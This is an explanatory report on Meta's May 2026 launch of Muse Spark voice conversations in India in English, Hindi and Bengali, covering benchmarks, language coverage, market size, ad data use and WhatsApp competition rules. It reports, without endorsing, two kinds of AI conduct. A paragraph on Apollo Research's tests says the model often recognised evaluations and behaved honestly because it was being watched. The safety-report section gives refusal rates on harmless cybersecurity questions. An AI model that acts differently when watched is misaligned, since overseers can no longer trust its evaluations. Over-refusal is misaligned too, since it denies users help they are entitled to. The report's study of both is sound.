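# Meta AI's Muse Spark voice conversations in India: the May 2026 launch in English, Hindi and Bengali

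## Meta AI and the Muse Spark model

In mid-May 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched voice conversations with its AI assistant in India. Users could talk to the assistant in English, Hindi or Bengali and switch languages mid-conversation, as Lakshmi reported in *Meta AI is rolling out Muse Spark across its apps*. The feature runs on Muse Spark, a language model Meta released on 8 April.

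### The assistant and where people reach it

Meta AI is Meta's general-purpose assistant. People use it to ask questions, plan trips, make images and look for things to buy. It has its own app and a website, meta.ai. It is also available in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and in Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses.

All of these share one name, but Meta updates them at different times and gives them different features, so news about "Meta AI" is easy to misread. In its product announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta put the new model into the app and the website immediately and promised it to WhatsApp and the others "in the coming weeks". The new voice mode arrived in May as a feature of the Meta AI app. Going by that announcement, someone in Kolkata who used Meta AI only in WhatsApp would have needed a second app to try the voice mode.

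The assistant also differs from the model it runs on. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, tests both, using "Muse Spark" for the language model alone and "Meta AI" for the model combined with Meta's standing instructions, tools and safeguards. For example, the model alone wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, while Meta AI in its default chat mode refused 30.3%. Meta warned that it changes the product often, so the figures for Meta AI hold only for the weeks around launch.

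### How Meta built the model

Muse Spark came out of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit Meta created in 2025 after a disappointing year with its earlier Llama models. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and hired researchers on pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang's team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods from scratch.

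Meta describes Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", the first and least ambitious of a planned series. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta published neither the architecture nor the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), so outsiders cannot check whether it is small. In its technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta says that matching its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, takes less than a tenth of the computing that model needed.

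Users of the app and website can choose between two modes. Instant, the default, answers straight away. Thinking makes the model reason through a problem step by step before replying, which no earlier Meta model did. For larger requests, the assistant can start several subagents that work on different parts of the job at the same time. In Meta's example of planning a family holiday in Florida, one subagent drafts the itinerary, another compares Orlando with the Keys, and a third looks for activities children would enjoy. A further mode, Contemplating, has several agents propose solutions to a hard problem, refine them and combine the results.

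Speed matters more in speech than in text, since a user hears only silence while a model reasons. Meta trained Muse Spark to limit its reasoning, though for text as much as for voice. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results, Meta rewarded correct answers but penalised long reasoning. On some mathematics problems, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to reach the same answers in far fewer steps, and then reasoned longer again to solve more. The model was also economical in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, whose *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that it used 58 million tokens (short chunks of text) to complete the firm's standard set, compared with 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both at high effort settings.

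Published accounts differ slightly on the model's inputs and outputs. Meta's technical post calls it "natively multimodal" and emphasizes its handling of images, but doesn't list its inputs and outputs. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) and *Life After Llama* both report that it accepts voice, text and images and produces only text. Artificial Analysis lists text and images as inputs, without mentioning speech, and only text as output. Kahn writes that the model also produces images. Text-only output seems better supported, and Kahn may have been describing the assistant as a whole, which can make pictures.

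If so, Muse Spark cannot produce audio itself, and another component has to turn its text into spoken Hindi or Bengali. How good the assistant sounds therefore depends partly on software that Meta did not describe in its April or May announcement. Meta also did not explain in either announcement whether the voice mode feeds a user's speech directly to the model or transcribes it first with a separate program.

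### What the tests found

Meta published a long list of benchmark results with the release, comparing Muse Spark with the leading models of that month. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta generally gave each rival the better of two scores, the one the rival's developer reported or the one Meta measured. The table compares some of these results with those of Artificial Analysis, which had early access to the model and ran its own tests.

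| Test | Who ran it, and where reported | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | Meta, in Kahn | 89.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| HealthBench Hard (health questions), % | Meta, in *Life After Llama* | 42.8 | 40.1 | lower | lower |
| CharXiv (reading charts and figures), % | Meta, in *Life After Llama* | 86.4 | 82.8 | 80.2 | – |
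| Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | Artificial Analysis, in *Life After Llama* | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Coding Index | Artificial Analysis, in *Life After Llama* | 47 | 57 | 56 | – |
| GDPval-AA (office and professional tasks), rating | Artificial Analysis | 1427 | 1676 | 1320 | – |

The two sets of results largely agree. Muse Spark was close to the best models of April 2026 in general reasoning, ahead of them on some health and image tests, and clearly behind in coding. It was also weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with software tools. Meta acknowledged both gaps in its post, and an executive told Axios that the model did not set a new state of the art. Muse Spark was still a very large improvement on Meta's earlier Llama 4 Maverick, which had scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, though without step-by-step reasoning.

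Some of the headline numbers need care. Meta reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, using Contemplating mode; Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% without it. Meta also claimed a narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on an agentic browsing test, 74.8% to 73.7%. It ran rivals' models in its own software for tests of this type and acknowledged that they might do better in an environment tuned for them, so a one-point lead means little. Artificial Analysis' index scores are also not comparable over time. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published in July, lists the April model at 43 and GPT-5.4 at 51, both several points lower than three months earlier, presumably because the firm had made the index harder.

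Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised test situations more often than any model it had examined. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. In a follow-up, Meta found that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. This awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations that Meta checked. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities, and Meta went ahead with the release. The finding casts more doubt on tests of conduct, such as honesty under pressure, than on tests of knowledge.

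The larger problem for Indian users of the voice mode is that almost none of these results bear on what they would hear. The tests in Meta's methodology document cover reasoning, images, coding, tool use and health. None measures speech recognition, and none is described as covering an Indian language. Meta also ran these comparisons at the highest reasoning setting, whereas the default chat mode is Instant. Its announcements don't specify which mode answers spoken questions.

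One text-based test in the safety report did include Hindi. Meta gave the model a person's country, age, gender and education, plus nine examples of answers that the person had preferred, and asked it to predict which of several new answers that person would like best. With 675 participants in India, Muse Spark chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did about as well for the other four countries in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes passed 45%. The results are mild evidence that Muse Spark does not serve Indian preferences notably worse than American or French ones, but the test did not measure how well it understands spoken Hindi.

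### The break with Llama

Observers had reason to distrust Meta's numbers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The launch post, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed that score to an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which was different from the version anyone could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and changed its rules. It also said publicly that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please human voters (Willison, 2025).

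LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd, below models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said in its defence that it routinely experiments with different versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

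Artificial Analysis' results considerably weaken the suspicion that Meta had done the same again, since an outside firm reached broadly similar conclusions about the model's strengths and weaknesses, but they do not remove it entirely. LMArena could expose the Llama 4 discrepancy because Llama was an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published the trained parameters and anyone could download, run and modify it. Muse Spark was closed, and at launch Meta offered outside access only to selected partners through a private preview, so few people could repeat the tests. Kahn observed that this made the model harder to access than its rivals' paid products.

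Developers who had built on Llama also lost out, because Muse Spark was not released as an open model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would include open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The software vendor Mixpeek lists an open-weight version from October 2026. By then, Meta had also released Muse Spark 1.3 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026) and the newer Muse Wonder models (Webindia123, *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models to advance personal superintelligence push*, 2026).

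The exact date when Indian users moved from Llama to Muse Spark is a little unclear. In April, Meta wrote that the Instant and Thinking modes would come to the app and website wherever those were available, with other new features starting in the United States. Yet The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark AI Assistant With Multilingual Voice Interaction Features* and The Mainstream's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI model in India* both treat May as the month when the model reached India and replaced the Llama-based system there.

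### The update of 12 May

On 12 May Meta added new features to its April announcement. It addressed the update to users in general and did not mention India, Hindi or Bengali.

Voice Conversations came first. In the Meta AI app, a user can now interrupt the assistant, change the subject, or "swap languages". During the conversation, the assistant can also generate images and show maps or Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook.

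Linguists call moving between languages code-switching, whether between sentences or within one. A Hindi speaker might tell the assistant, "Kal meeting hai, toh please ek reminder set kar do", meaning "There's a meeting tomorrow, so please set a reminder." The words "meeting", "please", "reminder" and "set" are English, while the other words and the grammar are Hindi. Meta's phrase could cover a sentence like that, or only the simpler case of asking one question in English and the next in Hindi. Lakshmi, writing about the Indian version, describes users switching "in the middle of a chat", which could also mean either.

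Live AI lets a user point the phone's camera at something and ask about it in real time. Meta's examples are a landmark on the street and a problem around the house. The feature already existed on Meta's glasses, and Meta brought it to the phone app in May.

Meta launched shopping mode in April, when it mostly drew ideas from brands and creators on Meta's own networks. In May Meta added listings from Facebook Marketplace, its service for local buying and selling. A user can ask for a desk, for example, and see used ones nearby alongside new ones from shops across the internet, with a map of where each item is, then narrow the results by price, style or distance. Typing @ and the name of a brand or creator brings up that account's public posts and products in a grid. The mode combines the language model with data on users' interests and behaviour. Axios cautioned at the April launch that Meta's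 privacy policy sets few limits on what the company may do with anything users share with the assistant.

Meta also began adding Muse Spark to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads. It was testing "side chats", which let someone in a group chat ask the assistant a private question about the discussion, and a way to call on the assistant in Threads posts. Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses owners in the United States and Canada would get the new model over the following weeks, and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens, would get it in the summer. Meta gave no date for glasses anywhere else.

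## Meta AI in India before May 2026, and the size of the market

By May 2026 Indians had been using Meta AI for almost two years, and some were already talking to it in Hindi. The Tribune dates the Indian launch to 24 June 2024, when Meta put the assistant on WhatsApp, Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and meta.ai. It was free, ran on Llama 3 and started in English only. Meta's launch post suggested mostly typed uses, such as asking for restaurant ideas in a WhatsApp group, having the assistant write a multiple-choice test, or describing an image for it to draw.

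Hindi followed on 23 July, 29 days later. Meta (2024) counted Hindi twice among the update's seven new languages, once in its own script, Devanagari, and once in Latin letters. The Latin version was useful because many Indians type Hindi with an English keyboard. The update did not add Bengali. It also let people on WhatsApp and meta.ai switch to Llama 405B, then Meta's largest model, for harder mathematics and coding questions.

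### Spoken Hindi arrives on the glasses

Speech became a prominent way to use Meta AI in India with Meta's smart glasses, which have no keyboard. Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale there on 19 May 2025, from 29,900 rupees. A wearer could say "Hey Meta" and ask about a historic site in Mumbai or what to cook with the ingredients on the counter. The glasses could also translate a live conversation, but Meta (2025) listed only English, French, Italian and Spanish for this, not Hindi or Tamil. Meta's later *How to use live translation on AI glasses* lists Hindi for glasses with an internet connection, but not Bengali, Telugu or Kannada.

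Meta announced Hindi support for the assistant on its Ray-Ban Meta glasses on 15 October 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Ray-Ban Meta glasses get Hindi support, UPI Lite payments feature in India* (2025). Wearers who chose Hindi in the settings could ask questions, take photos and videos, answer calls and texts, and control music. Meta was also testing voice payments, which would let wearers look at a shop's QR code and say "Hey Meta, scan and pay" to pay up to 1,000 rupees from the bank account linked to their WhatsApp.

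Meta wrote that it used "tools from Sarvam", an Indian company that develops language models, for the Hindi version. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sarvam Partners with Meta to Bring Indic Voices to AI Glasses* describes the feature as powered by Sarvam's models. Sarvam wrote in its announcement of bringing "Indic voices" to the glasses, which suggests that it supplied at least some of the speech technology. Neither company said which parts of the system each had supplied, so it is hard to tell how much Hindi speech technology of its own Meta had seven months before it launched Voice Conversations in India.

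The same October update offered an AI version of the voice of Deepika Padukone, one of India's best-known film actors. It spoke Indian English, not Hindi. Users could hear it on the glasses and in the Meta AI app, which could already take spoken questions and answer aloud, so spoken interaction predated the May 2026 launch.

Meta added Telugu and Kannada to the glasses in December 2025. Republic World's *Meta AI Speaks Telugu and Kannada on Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2025) lists nearly the same functions as for Hindi, including calls and messages, and names no partner company.

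Meta offered four more Indian languages through partners, but these versions were worse. A help page that Meta seems to have last updated around March 2026 lists Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Punjabi among 18 "additional languages" from unnamed partners. In these languages, the wearer might be unable to make calls, send messages or share anything by voice, use Live AI, or choose the assistant's voice. The glasses needed Wi-Fi to use these languages at all, and could take longer to answer questions about what the wearer was looking at or to handle requests involving connected apps such as Spotify.

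The May launch was a bigger change for Bengali speakers than for Hindi speakers. Hindi had been a fully supported spoken language on the glasses since October, while Bengali had been a slower, partial option on a device that cost around 30,000 rupees. The launch made Bengali one of three languages in a phone app.

### Is India the largest market?

News reports about Meta AI in India often describe the country as the assistant's largest market. The claim goes back to Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, who told investors on a call about the second quarter of 2024 that promising signs on WhatsApp had "coincided with India becoming our largest market for Meta AI usage", as NewsDrum reported on 1 August. *India becomes top market for Meta AI usage* (2024), a report by the news agency IANS in Telangana Today, credits the remark to Mark Zuckerberg, but the other reports credit Li.

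Li gave no figure for India, as BOOM's *Meta AI Sees India As Largest Market, Reveals CFO Susan Li* and Shinde's *India becomes the largest market for Meta AI usage, says senior executive* (2024) noted at the time. Li also didn't say whether "usage" meant people, questions or time spent. The only number given was "billions of queries" worldwide since the assistant launched in 2023.

The claim is plausible, since India has far more WhatsApp users than most countries have people, but it is weaker than it sounds. Meta AI had been in India for about five weeks and was available in only 22 countries. Several of the countries most likely to challenge India were missing. Brazil, the Philippines and the United Kingdom didn't get Meta AI until October 2024, and Indonesia was still waiting then. A country could also, in principle, rank first among 22 with just under 5% of total usage, though India's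 share was surely much higher.

According to Meta, India was Meta AI's largest market by usage in mid-2024. The company does not appear to have repeated the ranking with a figure, or to have updated it after the assistant spread to more countries. India may well still be first.

The number of people who use Meta AI in India is a separate question, and here the available figures are easy to confuse:

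- WhatsApp had about 500 million users in India in 2024, according to BOOM. The number of Indians who use at least one Meta app must be at least as large, since it includes all of them.
- Meta AI had almost 500 million monthly users in October 2024, but that was the worldwide figure. Zuckerberg put it at 1 billion in May 2025. Meta has not said how many of them were in India.
- For the standalone Meta AI app, where Voice Conversations launched, there seems to be no public Indian figure at all.

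The relevant audience for the May 2026 voice launch is the WhatsApp users who had also installed the separate app, and their number is unknown. The total of 500 million WhatsApp users overstates this audience. Only some of those users ever asked the assistant anything, and a monthly count of the assistant's users includes anyone who asked it a single question that month.

### ChatGPT's Indian users

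OpenAI (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India. At the time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called India the company's second-largest market, after the United States.

OpenAI's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, told The Economic Times that by November India had become ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, and that its number of Indian users had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) points out that Singh gave neither a January figure nor a current one, so we can't properly calculate a total from the doubling. If the January figure was close to February's, the total would be roughly 200 million people a week.

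Meta and OpenAI can both be right that India is their largest market, because each company is ranking countries within its own product. Their statements don't show which assistant Indians use more. Even an Indian figure for Meta AI would be hard to compare with a weekly count if it were monthly, as Meta's figures usually are, because a monthly count includes less frequent users.

OpenAI has spent money to get these users. In August 2025 it launched ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, first in India, at 399 rupees a month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that anyone in India who signed up from 4 November would get the first year free. (The article gives the price as 399 rupees a year, but the plan is billed monthly.) The first free years ended in November 2026, just as Singh was saying the company's challenge was to turn active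 users into paying ones.

Google made a similar offer through Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, which began giving eligible customers 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan in October 2025. Meta AI had been free since 2024, but that gave it no particular price advantage over rivals that were giving away their better versions.

Singh's account of where the next users will come from closely matches Meta's reasoning for its launch. Singh said OpenAI is focusing on Hindi and regional languages because most of India does not use English as its main language. According to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), Singh also mentioned voice features and products designed first for Android and for cheap phones.

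### The language gap

In October 2024, about a year before Meta offered spoken Hindi, Google began offering Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its Gemini assistant, in Hindi. It announced that eight more Indian languages would follow in the coming weeks, including Bengali, which Meta offered in Voice Conversations about a year and a half later. In 2025 Google also brought Search Live to India in English and Hindi. Search Live lets people talk to Google Search and show it what their camera sees, much as Live AI does.

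How much these language lists matter depends on how many Indians speak each language. The best figures come from the 2011 census, because India has not published a newer count. The census found 528 million people with Hindi as their mother tongue and 97 million with Bengali, out of a population of 1.21 billion. The table lists the eleven largest languages alongside the voice products available or announced before May 2026.

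| Language | Mother-tongue speakers, 2011 (millions) | Share of population, % | Meta AI on glasses | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 | 43.6 | Yes, using Sarvam's tools | Yes |
| Bengali | 97 | 8.0 | Through a partner, limited | Yes |
| Marathi | 83 | 6.9 | Not listed | Yes |
| Telugu | 81 | 6.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Tamil | 69 | 5.7 | Not listed | Yes |
| Gujarati | 55 | 4.6 | Through a partner, limited | Yes |
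| Urdu | 51 | 4.2 | Not listed | Yes |
| Kannada | 44 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Odia | 38 | 3.1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Malayalam | 35 | 2.9 | Through a partner, limited | Yes |
| Punjabi | 33 | 2.7 | Through a partner, limited | Not listed |

Hindi and Bengali, the two Indian languages of the May launch, were the mother tongues of 51.7% of Indians in 2011. About 585 million people had a different first language. The nine languages that Google announced for Gemini Live covered about 86% of the population, and the languages on Meta's own glasses, counting the limited partner versions, covered about 72%.

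These shares don't show how many people can use a product. Many Indians speak Hindi as a second or third language, and including them brings the total to about 57% of the population. English adds more people, since roughly one Indian in ten reported speaking it, though almost none have it as a mother tongue. A Marathi speaker in Mumbai could quite possibly use Meta's voice mode in Hindi, but a Tamil speaker in a small town is much less likely to be able to.

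The census figure for Hindi also includes dozens of related mother tongues, among them Bhojpuri, with 51 million speakers, and Rajasthani, with 26 million. Only 322 million people named Hindi itself as their mother tongue. Together with Bengali speakers, they made up about 35% of the population. Someone who grew up speaking Bhojpuri will usually know standard Hindi too, but may speak it differently from the Hindi an assistant is designed to handle.

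### How Meta earns from India

India matters to Meta more for its number of users than for the revenue from each one. Meta does not publish revenue per user for India, but it used to publish it by region. In the last regional figures, for the fourth quarter of 2023, Facebook earned $68.44 per user in the United States and Canada, about twelve times the $5.52 it earned in Asia-Pacific. The Indian figure was probably even lower, because the Asia-Pacific average includes much richer countries such as Japan and Australia.

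Almost all of this money comes from advertising. Small businesses are a large part of the customer base in India. Prokerala's *Over 92 pc of businesses using Meta platforms in India are MSMEs* (2026) reports Meta's figure that more than 200,000 of them buy "click-to-WhatsApp" ads each month. Tapping such an ad on Facebook or Instagram opens a WhatsApp chat with the seller. Subscriptions are a newer source of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Meta One launches globally* (2026) reported in September on paid plans that include extra use of Meta's AI.

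Answering a question takes about as much computing in Kolkata as in Chicago, but the advertising income available to pay for a free assistant is many times smaller in India. This gives Meta a strong reason to run a small, cheap model there and to make the conversations useful for advertising.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to its AI features to help choose the posts and ads they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking may later get ads for hiking boots. The company exempted the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at the start, but not India. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or political views to target ads. Users cannot opt out and still use the assistant. Meta uses chats with the assistant in WhatsApp to personalise its other apps only if the person has linked their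 WhatsApp account to those apps.

WhatsApp data is also the subject of a long-running Indian case. In 2024, the Competition Commission of India, the national antitrust regulator, ruled on WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy. It fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, and barred WhatsApp for five years from sharing data with other Meta companies for advertising. Among other things, it found that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its position in online display advertising, according to Wolters Kluwer.

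An appeals tribunal later removed the five-year ban but kept requirements that WhatsApp tell users how it shares their data and give them a choice. In December 2025 the tribunal clarified that these requirements cover every purpose outside WhatsApp, including advertising. Meta and WhatsApp promised to comply by 16 March 2026, according to the law firm Fox Mandal. The main appeals, including the regulator's attempt to restore the ban, were still before the Supreme Court at that point.

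The case began before Meta used assistant chats for advertising, and it is not settled how far the case protects questions people ask Meta AI inside WhatsApp. It protects people using Voice Conversations even less, because they talk to the assistant in a separate app.

### WhatsApp's rule on rival chatbots

Meta's competitors also reached Indian users through WhatsApp for a while. Companies can connect their own software to WhatsApp through a business interface, and some AI developers used it to offer general assistants. In October 2025 Meta changed the interface's terms to exclude them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the rule applies where AI is the main service on offer and still allows uses such as customer support. An Indian airline could keep a bot that answers questions about bookings, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact. The rule was due to take effect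 for existing businesses in January 2026.

European regulators intervened after complaints from three small AI companies. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and issued an interim order on 9 June 2026. The order does not apply in India.

In July, Manorama News' *വാട്സാപ്പിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026), a Malayalam report, warned of steep new fees for outside AI bots on WhatsApp, naming ChatGPT and Claude. Fees would imply that Meta had become willing to allow such bots if they paid, at least in some places. A high enough fee could have much the same effect as a ban on a company that offers a free product and earns very little per Indian user.

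India's competition regulator does not appear to have opened a case on the chatbot rule. Its 2024 decision shows that it is prepared to penalise Meta for using WhatsApp's position to help another part of the business, and a complaint about AI assistants could rest on a similar argument. But that decision was about data and advertising, and it doesn't settle whether Meta must allow rival assistants on WhatsApp.

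The rule protected Meta AI where it was already strongest. It helped the voice launch much less, because the standalone app competes directly on Indian phones with ChatGPT and Gemini, which already had large audiences and voice modes.

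## The May 2026 launch in India

Meta posted its update on Voice Conversations at 7:00 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 12 May 2026, which was 7:30 p.m. in India. Lakshmi's article about the Indian version was online the same day. The Bridge Chronicle had published its report by 14 May and The Mainstream by 15 May. The Deccan Herald, a Bengaluru newspaper, also covered the launch. Vocolife's *Meta AI India* is an AI-generated audio summary of the Deccan Herald's report.

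Meta does not appear to have published a separate announcement for India, but the Indian reports include details missing from the global post, such as the names of the languages, the cricket scores and a rough timetable for the remaining features. These details most likely came from a note or briefing that Meta gave to Indian journalists. The Bridge Chronicle attributes its account of natural pauses, language switching and cricket updates to Meta. The Mainstream and Vocolife cover the same points in nearly the same order. All three accounts are probably based on one text, either Meta's or the Deccan Herald's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be.

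There is even less evidence for the languages. Only Lakshmi names English, Hindi and Bengali, while the other reports mention switching between languages without listing any. The list is probably right, since Lakshmi gives it twice and none of the other reports contradicts it. Hindi is an unsurprising choice because Meta already supported it fully on its glasses. Bengali is less obvious, since the glasses had only a limited version of it and supported Telugu and Kannada better. Meta may have chosen Bengali because it has more speakers in India than either of those languages.

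### Talking to the assistant

Voice Conversations worked only in the Meta AI app, though The Bridge Chronicle reported that Meta planned to bring Muse Spark to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger "soon".

The app is free, with optional in-app purchases, and none of the Indian reports mentions a charge for voice. According to Meta's App Store listing, the iPhone version needs iOS 17.2 or later, which rules out most models from before 2018. The app also runs on Android, which most phones in India use, but the May reports did not say which Android versions or phones the voice mode needed.

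*Meta launches new AI app with Voice chat and Social Feed* (Nigam, 2025) reported that the app launched in April 2025 with voice in only a few countries, and that users in India could only use text. Meta had added voice to the app in India by October 2025, so the changes in May 2026 were faster responses, conversations that users could interrupt, and the choice of Hindi and Bengali.

According to Meta's help page on chatting with the assistant, the user starts a voice conversation by opening the app, tapping the voice button before sending any text and giving the app access to the microphone. Saying "Hang up" or "I'm done" ends the conversation. The user can also keep talking while using another app, and the phone shows that the microphone is still in use. Someone could therefore ask the assistant to convert cups to grams while reading a recipe in a browser.

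Going by Meta's description, someone in Kolkata could ask in Bengali about trains to the coast, then interrupt the answer to ask in English about buses instead. Lakshmi says the assistant can also reply aloud in Hindi or Bengali.

The Indian reports also mention pauses, but they leave unclear whether the user or the assistant is pausing. The Bridge Chronicle says users can speak casually "with human-like pauses", which implies that the assistant waits when someone stops to think. Vocolife describes "human-like conversations, complete with pauses", which could equally mean that the assistant pauses in its own speech. Waiting for the user would be much more useful, because a voice assistant that treats every short silence as the end of a question will keep talking over people, especially those searching for a word in their second language. Meta's post doesn't mention pauses.

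Users could also ask for news and live cricket scores, a detail that appears in the Indian reports but not in Meta's global post. Cricket scores were a sensible example for an Indian audience in May, when the Indian Premier League, the country's main professional cricket competition, is usually nearing its final. The reports do not specify which matches the assistant covered or how far its scores lagged behind play.

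The Bridge Chronicle and The Mainstream both mention the assistant's images, maps and Reels in their articles about the Indian launch, though neither reports seeing them work. Indian users probably had these features from the start, because Meta describes them as part of a voice conversation and not as a separate product. This is uncertain because Meta launched the April features in the United States first and brought them to other countries later.

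The app's menus are available in more Indian languages than its voice mode. Meta's App Store listing gives 39 languages for the app's buttons and settings, including Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Apparently, a Tamil speaker could set the app to Tamil but would still have to speak to it in English, Hindi or Bengali.

The same listing names 15 types of data that the app may collect and link to the user's identity, including location, contacts, financial information and "surroundings". Meta's help page says that when the assistant cannot answer a question, Meta shares the user's message and general information, such as their region, with selected partners, which the page does not name.

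### Did Live AI and shopping arrive too?

The reports conflict on whether Indians also got Live AI and the expanded shopping mode, the other two main features in Meta's update of 12 May. The table compares their wording.

| Report | Suggests the features had arrived | Suggests they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Lakshmi | Muse Spark is bringing "new Facebook Marketplace shopping tools to India" | – |
| The Bridge Chronicle | Lists Live AI and shopping among the "key features" | "Indian users can access only the voice interaction feature" |
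| The Mainstream | The app "now supports Live AI" | "only the voice conversation feature is available for users in India" |
| Vocolife | – | Live AI and shopping "will roll out later this year" |

The Bridge Chronicle and The Mainstream both seem to contradict themselves. The simplest explanation is that they described the worldwide product first and explained the Indian restriction near the end. The Mainstream says the app "now supports Live AI" two paragraphs before it says Indians cannot use it yet, so a reader who stopped in between would have been misled.

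Lakshmi's article is harder to reconcile with the others, but it is weak evidence that the shopping tools had reached India. Apart from the Indian languages, it closely follows Meta's global post, including the release of Muse Spark on glasses in the United States and Canada. The claim about shopping tools coming to India appears only in the summary under the headline. The body explains how shopping mode and the camera feature work but not where they are available, and its question-and-answer section says only that Live AI is in the phone app.

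The other three reports are more convincing because they state a specific restriction. A writer condensing a global announcement could easily leave out a restriction, but is unlikely to invent one and a promise of release later in the year. The restriction also matches how Meta had handled its April features.

The main weakness is that the three reports probably have a common origin, so any error in the original text would appear in all of them. Anyone in India with the app could easily have checked for the camera and Shopping features. According to Meta's help page, the camera button is inside the voice chat, and Shopping is in the same menu as the Instant and Thinking modes. The page doesn't settle whether they were available in India, because it states that some features may not be available in every area but doesn't list the areas. Meta also tends to release features gradually, so a few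 Indian users might have had one of them early.

Voice was very likely the only one of the three that Meta had released in India by mid-May, though Indians could still type to the assistant as before. The next table applies this reading to the whole announcement.

| Feature | In Meta's global post | Usable in India in mid-May 2026 | Promised for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Conversations | Yes, without naming languages | Yes, in English, Hindi and Bengali | – |
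| News and cricket scores by voice | No | Yes, according to Indian reports | – |
| Images, Reels and maps while talking | Yes | Probably | – |
| Live AI in the phone app | Yes | Very probably not | Later in 2026 |
| Shopping mode with Marketplace listings | Yes | Very probably not | Later in 2026 |
| Muse Spark in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Yes, starting gradually | Apparently not yet | "Soon" |
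| Muse Spark on Meta's glasses | Yes, in the US and Canada | No | No date |

The Indian coverage could also mislead readers about the last row. The Mainstream reported that Muse Spark had expanded to Meta's smart glasses but did not mention that the expansion excluded India. Indian owners of the glasses could still talk to Meta AI, but Meta had not announced the new model for them.

### What shopping mode would need in India

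If Meta released shopping mode in India, its usefulness there would depend partly on local sellers, because half of what Meta added in May relies on people nearby having listed things for sale on Facebook Marketplace. According to Meta's *Facebook Marketplace AI system*, users can search for listings in a chosen location or radius within their own country. A map of used desks within five kilometres of home is helpful if forty people in the area are selling one, but much less so if only two are, however well the assistant understands the request.

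Marketplace had a slow start in India. Facebook launched it in some cities in early 2018, competing with OLX and Quikr, two established Indian classifieds sites. Quikr already operated in 1,000 cities, according to Inc42's *Facebook Marketplace Goes Live In Select Cities In India*. Later that year, the Indian business news site Entrackr wrote that Marketplace had failed to hold users' attention, even though Facebook had about 270 million users in the country. Facebook was not alone in struggling, since Entrackr also reported that OLX and Quikr had reached less than 10% of Indian internet users after a decade. This evidence is eight years old, and Marketplace may have grown a lot since. Meta does not seem to have published a recent count of Indian listings, which would be the most useful number for judging shopping mode's prospects there.

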